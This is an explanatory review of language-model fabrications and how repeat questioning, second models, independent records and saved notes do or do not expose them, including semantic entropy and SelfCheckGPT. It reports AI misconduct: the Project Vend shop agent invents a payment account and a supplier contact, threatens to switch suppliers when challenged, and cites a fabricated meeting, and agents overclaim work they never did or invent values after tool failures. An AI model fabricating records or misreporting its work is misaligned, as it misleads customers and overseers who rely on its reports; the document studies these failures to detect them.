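# Whether fabricated AI outputs survive later checks, and the role of independent ground truth

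## Fabricated records, later checks and ground truth

A language model generates text by sampling. Training gives it a probability distribution over the possible continuations of any text. The model answers a question by drawing a continuation from that distribution, one fragment at a time, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Answers vary more when the distribution is spread more evenly across competing answers.

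A language model can produce a likely continuation that is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year for his doctoral dissertation, and no title or year was correct.

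An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a web search, a database query or an email program. The model writes a request, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, an agent running on the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and wrote to customers. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once. For a while, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

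### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is model output that presents as fact something with no source in the input, the tool results or the world. Many researchers say "hallucination" instead, and often use it for any plausible falsehood. A fabricated record is a fabrication in a form that others may rely on, such as a citation, a log entry, a line in a medical transcript or a row of data.

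A fabrication differs from an ordinary mistake in having no source that the model got wrong. Putting a real battle in the wrong year is a mistake, while describing a battle that never happened is a fabrication. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for training systems that detect hallucinations, makes a similar distinction between "fact contradiction" and "fact fabrication", but bases it on whether established knowledge can directly refute the statement. Its definition therefore depends on whether a check is possible. Under a definition by source, an invented court case is a fabrication whether or not anyone keeps a list of court cases to check it against. False details about real things are harder to classify. Kalai has a birthday, so each wrong date contradicts a fact, yet three different dates in three attempts hardly look like the garbled memory of one source.

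An outdated fact also had a source and was once true. A model that names last year's minister is repeating its training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests outdated knowledge with one set of questions and uses another for cases where a model supplies a value that a given document does not contain. The two failures call for different remedies, since newer data would correct the minister's name but would not stop a model from supplying a value missing from the document.

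One can identify a fabrication by comparing a model's output with what the model had in front of it. Calling the output a lie also makes a claim about belief. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, evaluate lie detection on models that generate statements they believe to be false. Whether a model believes anything is hard to establish, but the comparison does not require an answer. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) applies this principle to agents that review files. It classifies a final report as an overclaim when the agent's own transcript shows that it did not do the work it reports, such as reading a file that it never opened, and infers nothing about intent.

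### Repeat consistency and external consistency

A later check tests an output again by asking the same model, asking another model, or consulting a separate record. Such checks measure either repeat consistency or external consistency. Repeat consistency is how often the same model gives the same answer when asked the same thing again. External consistency is agreement between the output and data that the model did not produce.

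*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives a medical example of a model answering consistently but wrongly. The researchers gave two versions of Llama3-8B a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Both made the same error, so a benchmark that asks once would score them alike. The researchers then shuffled the answer options and asked again. The base version changed its choice with the order, while the version further trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question exposed the base version's answer as unstable but made the other version's answer look reliable. Recognizing that tetracycline is the wrong choice requires separate knowledge of the drug.

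A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly. A reader without outside knowledge can tell that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, but because of self-consistent errors, two answers that agree may both be wrong.

Ground truth means the facts, or the record that people accept as settling them. The term was in use in remote sensing by 1972, when NASA applied it to calibration data about materials on the earth's surface. Checking a language model's output against ground truth usually means finding an independent record, one whose content was not caused by the output under test or by the source of its error.

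The first half of that definition rules out copies. An experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) shows why the second half is needed. The researchers gave agents tasks on real files and databases and made some of the tools fail. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Comparing the answer with the tool's output would not have revealed the error, because both came from the same truncated read. Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks agents' answers against tool outputs. It reduced the share of runs with false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all fault types, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on truncated data.

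### An invented parcel

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a shop's support agent where a parcel is. The agent calls the carrier's lookup tool, which returns the status "ok" with an empty data field. The agent replies, "Delivered 12 March, signed by J. Hall." Neither the tool result nor the customer's message contained a date or a name.

It would have been an ordinary mistake if the tool had returned 21 March and the agent had written 12 March, or an outdated fact if the agent had repeated "in transit" from a lookup the week before. An honest reply would have said that the carrier's service returned no delivery data.

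Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test cases of nearly this kind. Each requires an exact value, such as a bank balance or a stock quantity, that only a tool can supply. The software forces the agent to call the tool, which never returns anything usable, even on retries. On the 688 cases in which the value lay within the tool's stated purpose, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave what the researchers call a dishonest response 14.1% of the time. Almost all of these were fabrications; in the rest, the model declined but gave a false reason. The rate depended most on whether the tool reported its failure. It was zero when the tool returned an explicit error message, 8.1% when it returned the status "ok" and an empty result, as in the parcel case, and 45.3% when it returned "ok" and the word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

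These rates cover more than pure invention, since they count answers that pass on the unusable text as if it were the value ("The current balance is #Zx!!") as well as answers that make up a sum of money. The main results also come from a single 2025 model, and a related model graded them, with human labels on a sample of only 30 responses. Kaynar and colleagues tested four other models and found confident false answers in 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool, but their definition is also wide and counts a correct sum over truncated rows as fabrication. The parcel reply is therefore a minority outcome in these tests, but not a rare one.

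Suppose now that the customer doubts the reply. Four later checks are within reach.

#### Asking the agent again

If the customer writes "Are you sure?" in the same conversation, the model continues from a text that already contains "Delivered 12 March, signed by J. Hall". It can confirm the delivery without any new information. Asking in a new conversation removes that influence. If the lookup fails again, the agent may report the failure or give a different date and name, and either result would show that something was wrong with the first reply. It may also give the same date, which would not show whether the first reply was true. If the lookup now works, the agent may well correct itself, but in that case the carrier's data exposed the fabrication and the repeated question only prompted the lookup.

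In Project Vend, challenging a fabrication made the agent's behavior worse. The agent had described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that serviced the shop, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for other restocking services. In the exchanges that followed, it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons.

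Challenging a model about a fabrication sometimes brings an admission. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recounts a session in which Claude Fable 5 misdescribed what a program file did, in the same tone it used to report accurate measurements. The user noticed inconsistencies and challenged it, and after a check of the source documents the model admitted that it had made up the description. This account covers a single session and comes from the person who ran it. The admission is also model output, generated in the same way as the false description, so the program file is better evidence than the admission.

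#### Asking a second model

A second model without access to the carrier cannot find out where the parcel is. If it is given only the customer's question, it should decline to answer. If it invents an answer instead, it will probably not produce the same date and signature (12 March, J. Hall), since nothing about this parcel is likely to be in its training data, and the mismatch would alert the customer. If it is given the first agent's reply and asked whether it looks right, it can judge only whether the reply is plausible, and the reply is plausible because it gives a date and a signature, as a delivery report would.

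Even a match between two models that worked separately can mislead, because inventions that follow a common pattern tend to coincide. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, found that 55% of the non-existent modules in the models' code appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other inventions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, compared with about 13% expected by chance. A parcel's date and signature leave more room for disagreement than a module name does, so a second model can sometimes expose a fabricated delivery record by contradicting it, but its agreement is very weak evidence that the parcel was delivered.

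#### Querying the carrier's database

Drivers' scanners fill the carrier's database, and nothing the agent wrote affected it. If the entry reads "held at depot since 11 March", it refutes the agent's report of a delivery on 12 March. If it reads "delivered 14 March, signed by M. Osei", the parcel did arrive, but the agent still invented the details. A missing entry is harder to interpret, because the parcel could still exist unless the database lists every parcel the carrier handles.

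The agent's guess of 12 March and J. Hall could also happen to match the database. The customer would then have true information, and this check would not reveal that the agent had guessed. The execution log, the platform's own record of what the agent's tools returned, would reveal it by showing an empty result, but the log does not record where the parcel is. The carrier's record is ground truth only in the sense that the parties accept it, since a driver can scan a parcel as delivered and leave it on the wrong doorstep.

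A check can lose its independence without anyone noticing. Suppose the agent is allowed to update orders and marks this one as delivered in the shop's own system. A clerk who opens the order to verify the customer's complaint will find a delivery dated 12 March, which looks like a second source even though the agent entered it.

#### Reading the agent's saved note

Many agents write notes for later sessions. If this agent saved "Parcel delivered 12 March, signed by J. Hall" after replying, the note will match the reply, and a new session that reads it will report the delivery again without seeing that the lookup failed. Only a note written before the reply, such as "carrier lookup returned no data", could expose the fabrication. In Project Vend, the agent's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, and the agent then used that meeting to explain its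 behaviour to employees.

Claims can also lose their uncertainty when they are stored. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products that condense conversations into stored facts for agents. In every trial, both turned a tentative remark about an employee's promotion into a flat statement that she had administrator rights, and agents then granted her access because of it. A reply of "probably delivered on 12 March" could likewise be stored as a definite delivery date. When Kwon gave the agents a staff directory to check against the false memory, the three models tested stopped granting access wrongly. Kwon constructed the scenarios and made sure the directory was correct, so the experiment shows that an accurate second source can prevent this error, but not what happens when that source is out of date.

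The parcel raises two questions about fabricated records in general. Do fabrications tend to fail later checks, because the invented details change when someone asks the model again or conflict with data held elsewhere? And what happens to a fabrication when nothing outside the model can contradict it, because nobody made or kept a record, or nobody checks it?

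## Why invented details change or stay the same when a model is asked again

When asked again, a model is likely to repeat an invented detail if its probability distribution is peaked, with most of the probability on one answer. The detail is more likely to change if the distribution is flat, with similar probability on many answers.

### The chance that repeated answers agree

Suppose a question has n possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and someone asks it k times, each time in a new conversation. The chance that every attempt produces the first answer is p₁ᵏ. The attempts could instead agree on the second answer, with probability p₂ᵏ, or on any of the others, so the chance that they all agree is the sum:

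p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ

If an agent invents a delivery date and 100 dates are equally likely, two attempts agree with probability 100 × 0.01², or 1%. Five attempts all agree about once in 100 million trials. If instead one date has a probability of 0.8 and ten others have 0.02 each, two attempts agree about 64% of the time (0.8² + 10 × 0.02²) and five attempts all agree about 33% of the time, almost always on the favored date.

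A customer who asks twice would therefore catch the flat invention almost every time but miss the peaked one nearly two times in three. Asking five times would produce at least one conflicting date for the peaked invention about two times in three. If the favored date had a probability of 0.99, all five answers would agree 95% of the time. These figures would be the same if the favored date were correct, because they depend only on how the probability is spread across the possible dates.

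Fabricated records usually contain several details, which gives them more chances to change. If a delivery report had four invented details, each distributed like the peaked date and drawn independently, two reports would match in full only 17% of the time. In practice the details are not independent, because a model generates each one from text that already contains the earlier ones, so repeating the same date may make the same signature more likely.

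The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the distribution stays the same. The answer to a follow-up question in the same conversation is not independent of the earlier answer. Rewording the question or changing how the software samples from the model changes the distribution.

### Where flat distributions come from

Kalai and colleagues call a birthday an arbitrary fact because nothing else about a person indicates the date. In their mathematical model of such facts, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of candidates. A language model that never learned a person's birthday has no pattern from which to work it out, so its best prediction spreads probability almost evenly across 365 dates. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers about Adam Kalai's birthday are consistent with this, since three attempts would give three different dates 99% of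 the time if all dates were equally likely. Three answers are too few to prove it, though, because even the peaked distribution above would give three different dates about 9% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model can be expected to get arbitrary facts wrong, using the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data. The number of facts seen once helps estimate how many facts the data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday because it appears many times in the data, but they are more likely to miss the birthday of someone mentioned only in an obituary. The theorem behind the estimate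 requires the model to be calibrated, which means roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They noted that it gives no reason to expect invented references, since books and articles tend to appear in training data more than once. Models invent references anyway, so the rarity of a fact cannot be the only cause of invention.

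A model could also answer that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely do so because common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. In their view, training models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess.

### Where peaks come from

A model can lack the correct answer and still strongly favor one wrong answer. The simplest cause is a falsehood that the training data repeats. Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes error-free data, but they point out that models also reproduce the errors and misconceptions in real data. Ganesh and colleagues saw this effect when they compared TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, with Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical questions. Models scored about equally badly on both, but their errors on TruthfulQA were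 mostly consistent, while those on Med-HALT tended to change with the question's format. Copied misconceptions are mistakes rather than fabrications, but someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the two apart.

Naming conventions can lead a model to repeat an invented name that appears in no source. Software package names often just describe what the package does, so a model that has learned this convention may construct the same non-existent name on every attempt. The study of Rust code found that different models sometimes invented the same names.

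Models also have strong defaults when a question has no single correct answer. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested whether one-word answers to requests such as "name a bird", "name a dessert" or "name an author" could identify which of 94 language models wrote them. Random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. Ten well-chosen questions identified the model about 80% of the time, and 25 questions at least 96% of the time. This can work only if each model tends to repeat its answers and those answers differ between models. Models may well have similar defaults for invented details, such as the surname of a person who signed for a parcel.

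Training after the base stage can also change the shape of a model's output distribution. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. Poor calibration does not necessarily mean a sharper peak, but in the Lyme disease example it was the further-trained version of Llama3-8B that gave the same wrong answer every time.

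### The twenty-questions case

A model's statement about its own earlier choice can also be a fabrication. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Unlike a human player, they argue, the chatbot does not pick an object at the start. It generates answers that fit its earlier ones, and each new answer narrows the set of objects that would still fit. When the person gives up, the chatbot names one object from that set. If the person regenerates this last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which would not happen if it had picked one at the start.

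Regenerating the invented parcel report would likewise mean inventing its date and signature again.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examined whether a model silently makes a choice in its internal calculations by showing it ten numbered options and telling it to choose one secretly. A model computes its internal state from the text in front of it. Every run had the same text at this point, so all were in the same state and none could hold a choice of its own. When the researchers instead wrote "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" into the text, the model later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so it could reliably report a choice once one existed.

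Under this argument, a text could still lead the model to the same object in every run if the probability distribution is sharply peaked on that object. The chatbot would then seem to have committed to the object in advance. Different objects across runs are therefore good evidence that there was no earlier choice, but a repeated object does not confirm one. The paper does not claim that models cannot hold a hidden choice.

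Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models could choose a number and keep it hidden. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asked whether it was one particular number, and ran this 200 times for each of the ten numbers. If a player has picked a number and answers honestly, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers must add up to 1. Seven models never answered "yes", so their total was 0. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this is weak evidence that it had picked a number, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. Its "yes" answers clustered on 7, a number that people also favor when they pick one at random.

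Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user, or in coded form in the visible conversation. This matters more now that many models write hidden reasoning before they reply. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that the result depends on whether the software keeps this hidden text between turns.

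The proof concerns an agent that sees only the visible conversation. Suppose a game of Hangman so far fits both GALAXY and JUNGLE, and the player asks whether the word contains an A. The correct reply is "yes" for GALAXY and "no" for JUNGLE. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to reply "yes" in each and cannot be certain to answer correctly in both. To keep its answers consistent with one fixed word, it would have to reveal that word in the conversation.

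To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped games after four turns and continued each one in several separate copies. They asked the model to reveal its secret in one copy, and in each of the others asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four models that saw only the visible conversation passed in 2% to 12% of Hangman games. They did little better in a second game, playing a patient with a hidden illness (2% to 26%). When the software kept all the hidden reasoning, the models passed in 82% to 98% of Hangman games, but still in only 16% to 82% of patient games.

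In an informal trial of commercial chatbots in November 2025, Gemini 3 lost track of the word it had chosen for a guessing game. The displayed summary of its reasoning gave the word as GALAXY on the first turn. On the second turn, Gemini 3 told the player that the word contained no A, and the summary gave the word as JUNGLE.

Shanahan and colleagues' account therefore fits systems that discard hidden text better than systems that keep it. Keeping the text makes an answer stable without making it true, as the parcel agent's saved note would.

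### Why a fabrication holds within one conversation

The visible conversation can fix a detail just as a saved note can, so a second answer in the same conversation is not independent of the first. In another part of the ten-options experiment, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* sampled an option from the model, added it to the conversation and continued from there. The model's later preference matched the sampled option in about 99% of the continuations, and its explanations followed that option too. If invented dates behave the same way, a date that had only a 1% chance of appearing in the first answer would be repeated about 99% of the time when the customer asks again in the same conversation.

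A model that justifies a false answer can add new falsehoods to it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", which committed them to an answer before they had worked it out. When the answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equaled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers showed each model its own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Every claim in this second stage was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised both figures.

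This failure partly belongs to older models. Zhang and colleagues found that telling the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Many newer models reason first without being prompted. But the model continues from its own reasoning, so an early error there can lead to others. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly after reasoning step by step, snowballed claims appeared about 95% of the time.

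*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing through learned associations between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the conversation strengthens the association with the false output. On this account, asking the same question repeatedly in one conversation could entrench a fabrication, because each repeated answer adds another copy of the fabrication to the text.

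Earlier text probably has the strongest effect on details it states outright, since the model only has to copy them. Keeping many answers consistent is harder. In a second game, Huang and colleagues told models to pick an object, then asked up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. After about 75 questions on average, GPT-4o's answers no longer fit any of the 60 objects in the game.

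The lack of a hidden object does not seem to be the main cause of these contradictions, although Huang and colleagues say it is. In their own control, they told GPT-4o which object to use at every step and gave it the correct rankings, yet 145 of 200 games still ended in contradiction, compared with 173 without this help. Whatever the cause, a customer who asks about the driver, the depot and the time of delivery may expose a fabrication that would survive a second question about the date.

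### Why a repeated run at temperature zero proves little

Developers can use a setting called temperature to control how much a model's output varies. At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes likely continuations even more likely. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable continuation.

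If the peaked delivery date is treated as a single draw, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the favored date's probability from 0.8 to 0.994. Two attempts would then agree about 99% of the time instead of 64%, although the model would be unchanged.

At temperature 0, even a nearly flat distribution gives the same answer every time. If one date had a probability of 1.1% and 99 others had just under 1% each, the software would pick the first date on every run. The customer would see the same date each time, as with a well-known fact, even though 98.9% of the model's probability was on other dates. A second run on the same text repeats the same calculation, so it cannot show how probable the other dates were. A difference between two such runs would be more informative, because it would mean that something in the input, the model or the computation had changed.

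Huang and colleagues' number game shows the effect in a real model. At temperature 1, the version of GPT-4o that had seemed to make a choice answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials and sometimes answered "yes" to each of seven other numbers. At temperature 0.1, it answered "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials and to only two other numbers, and its "yes" rates for all the numbers added up to 0.985. These results look almost exactly like those of a player who had picked 7, but the lower temperature had only hidden the spread in the model's answers.

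Temperature 0 does not prevent false answers. Zhang and colleagues found high error rates at that setting, which they used for their main experiments, and similarly high rates at 0.6 and 0.9.

Changing the question slightly is a better test than repeating it exactly. When Ganesh and colleagues compared answers across prompts, they took the option the model rated most probable, adjusted for length, instead of sampling at random, so repeating the same prompt should have given the same answer. But on more than half of the Med-HALT questions, the chosen option changed with the structure of the prompt, even though overall accuracy hardly changed.

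Correct answers can also change when a question is reworded. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to reword factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but a wrong answer became more likely. They then took questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly and tried five rewordings of each. GPT-5 got at least one rewording wrong for about 26% of the questions in one set of simple factual questions, and for between 12% and 18% in two other sets. Ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer errors, since the researchers designed theirs to cause them. Another language model judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, so some of the wrong answers may have been answers to a slightly different question.

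## How instability is measured and what the measurements show

Measuring repeat consistency takes at least two answers from the same model. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with confidence, which is measured for a single answer using signals such as the probability the model gave it. Measuring consistency also requires choosing what to vary between attempts, such as the random draw or the wording of the question, and setting a rule for when two answers count as the same. The same set of wrong answers can look mostly stable under one rule and mostly unstable under another.

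### Comparing an answer with further samples

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) presented what they believed was the first method for detecting hallucinations without an external database or the model's internal probabilities. They reasoned that a model asked repeatedly about a subject it was trained on will tend to give the same facts, while invented facts will differ between attempts.

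The method takes one passage and generates more from the same model with the same prompt. It then scores each sentence of the original from 0, if the new passages support it, to 1, if they do not. In one of the five versions, a language model reads the sentence with each new passage and answers whether the passage supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of 20 answers are "no" and the other six are "yes", the sentence scores 0.7. The other versions replace this question with an automatic comparison, such as a classifier that recognizes contradictions.

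To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 people. They generated each original passage at temperature 0 and its 20 comparison passages at temperature 1. Annotators checked the 1,908 sentences in the originals and judged 39.9% entirely wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The resampling scores identified inaccurate sentences considerably better than GPT-3's word probabilities did.

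This was an easy test because GPT-3 made so many errors that flagging every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. The annotators' labels were also uncertain, since on the 201 sentences that two people labeled, they agreed only moderately about which of the three categories applied.

Long passages cause another problem, because other samples can omit a fact without contradicting it. A true sentence about someone's school may have no support in 20 passages that happen to describe the person's career. The yes-or-no version would then give the sentence a high score, as if the model had invented it.

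### Semantic entropy

Two answers can also differ in wording but not in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

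The procedure starts by drawing ten answers to the same question at temperature 1. A language model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. If the software provides the probabilities of the sampled answers, P(c) is the total for the answers in group c, rescaled so that the totals for all groups add up to 1. Otherwise, P(c) is the group's share of the ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this second version discrete semantic entropy and found that it worked about as well as the first.

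Suppose someone asks an agent ten times when a parcel arrived. Five answers mean 12 March, three mean 14 March and two mean 9 March. The discrete version gives:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. An entropy of 1.03 nats corresponds to a choice among about 2.8 equally likely answers, since e^1.03 ≈ 2.8. Other splits of ten answers give these values:

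| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 (all the same) | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 nats |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 nats |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 nats |

Ten answers give only an estimate of the model's distribution. If 100 dates were equally likely, the true entropy would be 4.61 nats, but the entropy calculated from ten answers cannot exceed 2.30. This hardly matters, because either value would cast doubt on the date. Underestimating the spread of a peaked distribution is more serious. If one date has a probability of 0.8 and ten others have 0.02 each, the true entropy is 0.96 nats, but all ten answers will give the favored date about 11% of the time, producing a score of 0.

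The grouping step can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method groups answers only if each implies the other, and the year alone does not imply the full date, so it put them in separate groups. It therefore predicted a confabulation, although the answers were compatible and the year was right.

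Farquhar and colleagues rated detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790, entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a method that asks the model whether its answer is true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy, the best of the three, therefore ranked the correct answer as more suspicious than the wrong one in about one in five pairs.

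The models in this comparison were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Some question sets came with passages containing the answers, which the researchers left out because models given the passages made too few errors to study.

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, does not address errors a model makes consistently. They still conclude that arbitrary answers are a main category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can in principle also detect other errors. This evidence is indirect, since the competing methods may have been poor at detecting those other errors.

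### Indirect questions

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues asked about individual claims instead of regenerating the whole passage. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This worked substantially better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

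An indirect question can test a suspect reference in the same way. Suppose a model cites an article by title, authors and journal. Asking whether the article exists allows only two answers, and if the model outputs "yes" with a probability of 0.9, two attempts agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whether or not the article exists. Asking in a new conversation who wrote an article with that title allows many more answers, so attempts can disagree much more often. If the model has no author stored for the title and ten names are equally likely, two attempts give the same name only 10% of the time.

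The new question has to leave out the authors in the original citation, or the model could copy them. Even then, the model may name different authors each time for a real article that appears rarely in its training data. It may also name the same researcher every time for an invented title, if that researcher dominates the field. Consistent answers therefore make it more likely that an article exists, but they don't prove it.

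### Ambiguity and self-consistency under changed prompts

Ganesh and colleagues measured consistency by changing the prompt, while using a fixed rule to pick each answer. They define two quantities for multiple-choice questions:

- The ambiguity of a benchmark is the proportion of its questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers.
- The self-consistency of a single question is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer.

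Suppose a model answers a question under 20 orderings of the options. If it chooses tetracycline 18 times and amoxicillin twice, the question's self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With a split of 17 to 3, it is 0.745. Ganesh and colleagues treat answers as consistent if self-consistency is at least 0.8, so only the 18–2 split qualifies. Both questions count fully toward ambiguity, as would a question with just one different answer out of 20.

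The tests covered 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On Med-HALT, ambiguity ranged from 31% to 70% and exceeded 50% for ten of the models. One version of Llama 2 answered about 35% of the questions correctly, varying by less than half a percentage point between orderings, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. Accuracy can stay level because about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

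Some correct answers were unstable too. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, the models answered 25% to 30% of questions correctly, but only 15% to 20% both correctly and consistently. A benchmark that uses one version of each prompt would also count the inconsistent correct answers, although a different ordering might have produced wrong ones.

Much of the instability on Med-HALT came from numerical answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave 1, 2, 3 or 4 as the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, depending on the ordering. On TruthfulQA, it consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but Parks's story is far better known.

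Ambiguity on TruthfulQA was only 14% to 23%, but the researchers changed the prompts differently for the two benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, they rearranged six example questions and answers that preceded the real question 50 times. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the question's own answer options 20 times. More versions can only raise ambiguity, so the number of versions does not explain TruthfulQA's low figure. Part of the difference could still arise because rearranging examples is a milder change than shuffling answer options.

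Access to an outside source can make answers less consistent. Ganesh and colleagues tested a system that searches Wikipedia and adds what it finds to the prompt. Without the search, Llama3-8B-Instruct mostly chose a statement that a bar owner had retired in 1992, and self-consistency on the question was 0.82. With the search, self-consistency fell to 0.45, because the system found a document with the correct year, 1989, for only some wordings of the prompt. The model corrected its answer for those wordings and kept its original answer for the others. In another case, the model's answer was correct without the search, but self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49 because the system retrieved unrelated documents for many of the wordings. Across the benchmark, the search increased the share of questions that models answered both correctly and consistently, but a drop in consistency on any one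 question could mean that the search had added either correct information or irrelevant material to the prompt.

An error may also persist under one kind of change but not another. Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, studied three small models that answer questions about images. They report that some wrong answers stay the same when the question is reworded but change when the image is altered slightly, while others stay the same when the image is altered but fail a test of logic. In that test, the model judges both "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". If it accepts both, one judgment must be wrong, and no one has to look at the image to know that.

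Ezzati and colleagues calculated agreement separately for changes to the image and changes to the text, and for statements and their negations. Combining these scores improved AUROC by up to 18.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier method that used only the models' answers. Their detector had to learn from answers that people had labeled right or wrong, so it needed ground truth for training but not to check new answers.

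### Whether detectors recognize errors or only instability

Ganesh and colleagues also examined what four common detection scores respond to. Two use the probabilities of the answer options, and a third compares the model's internal representations of the question and the answer. The fourth is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. It is named after SelfCheckGPT but involves no resampling.

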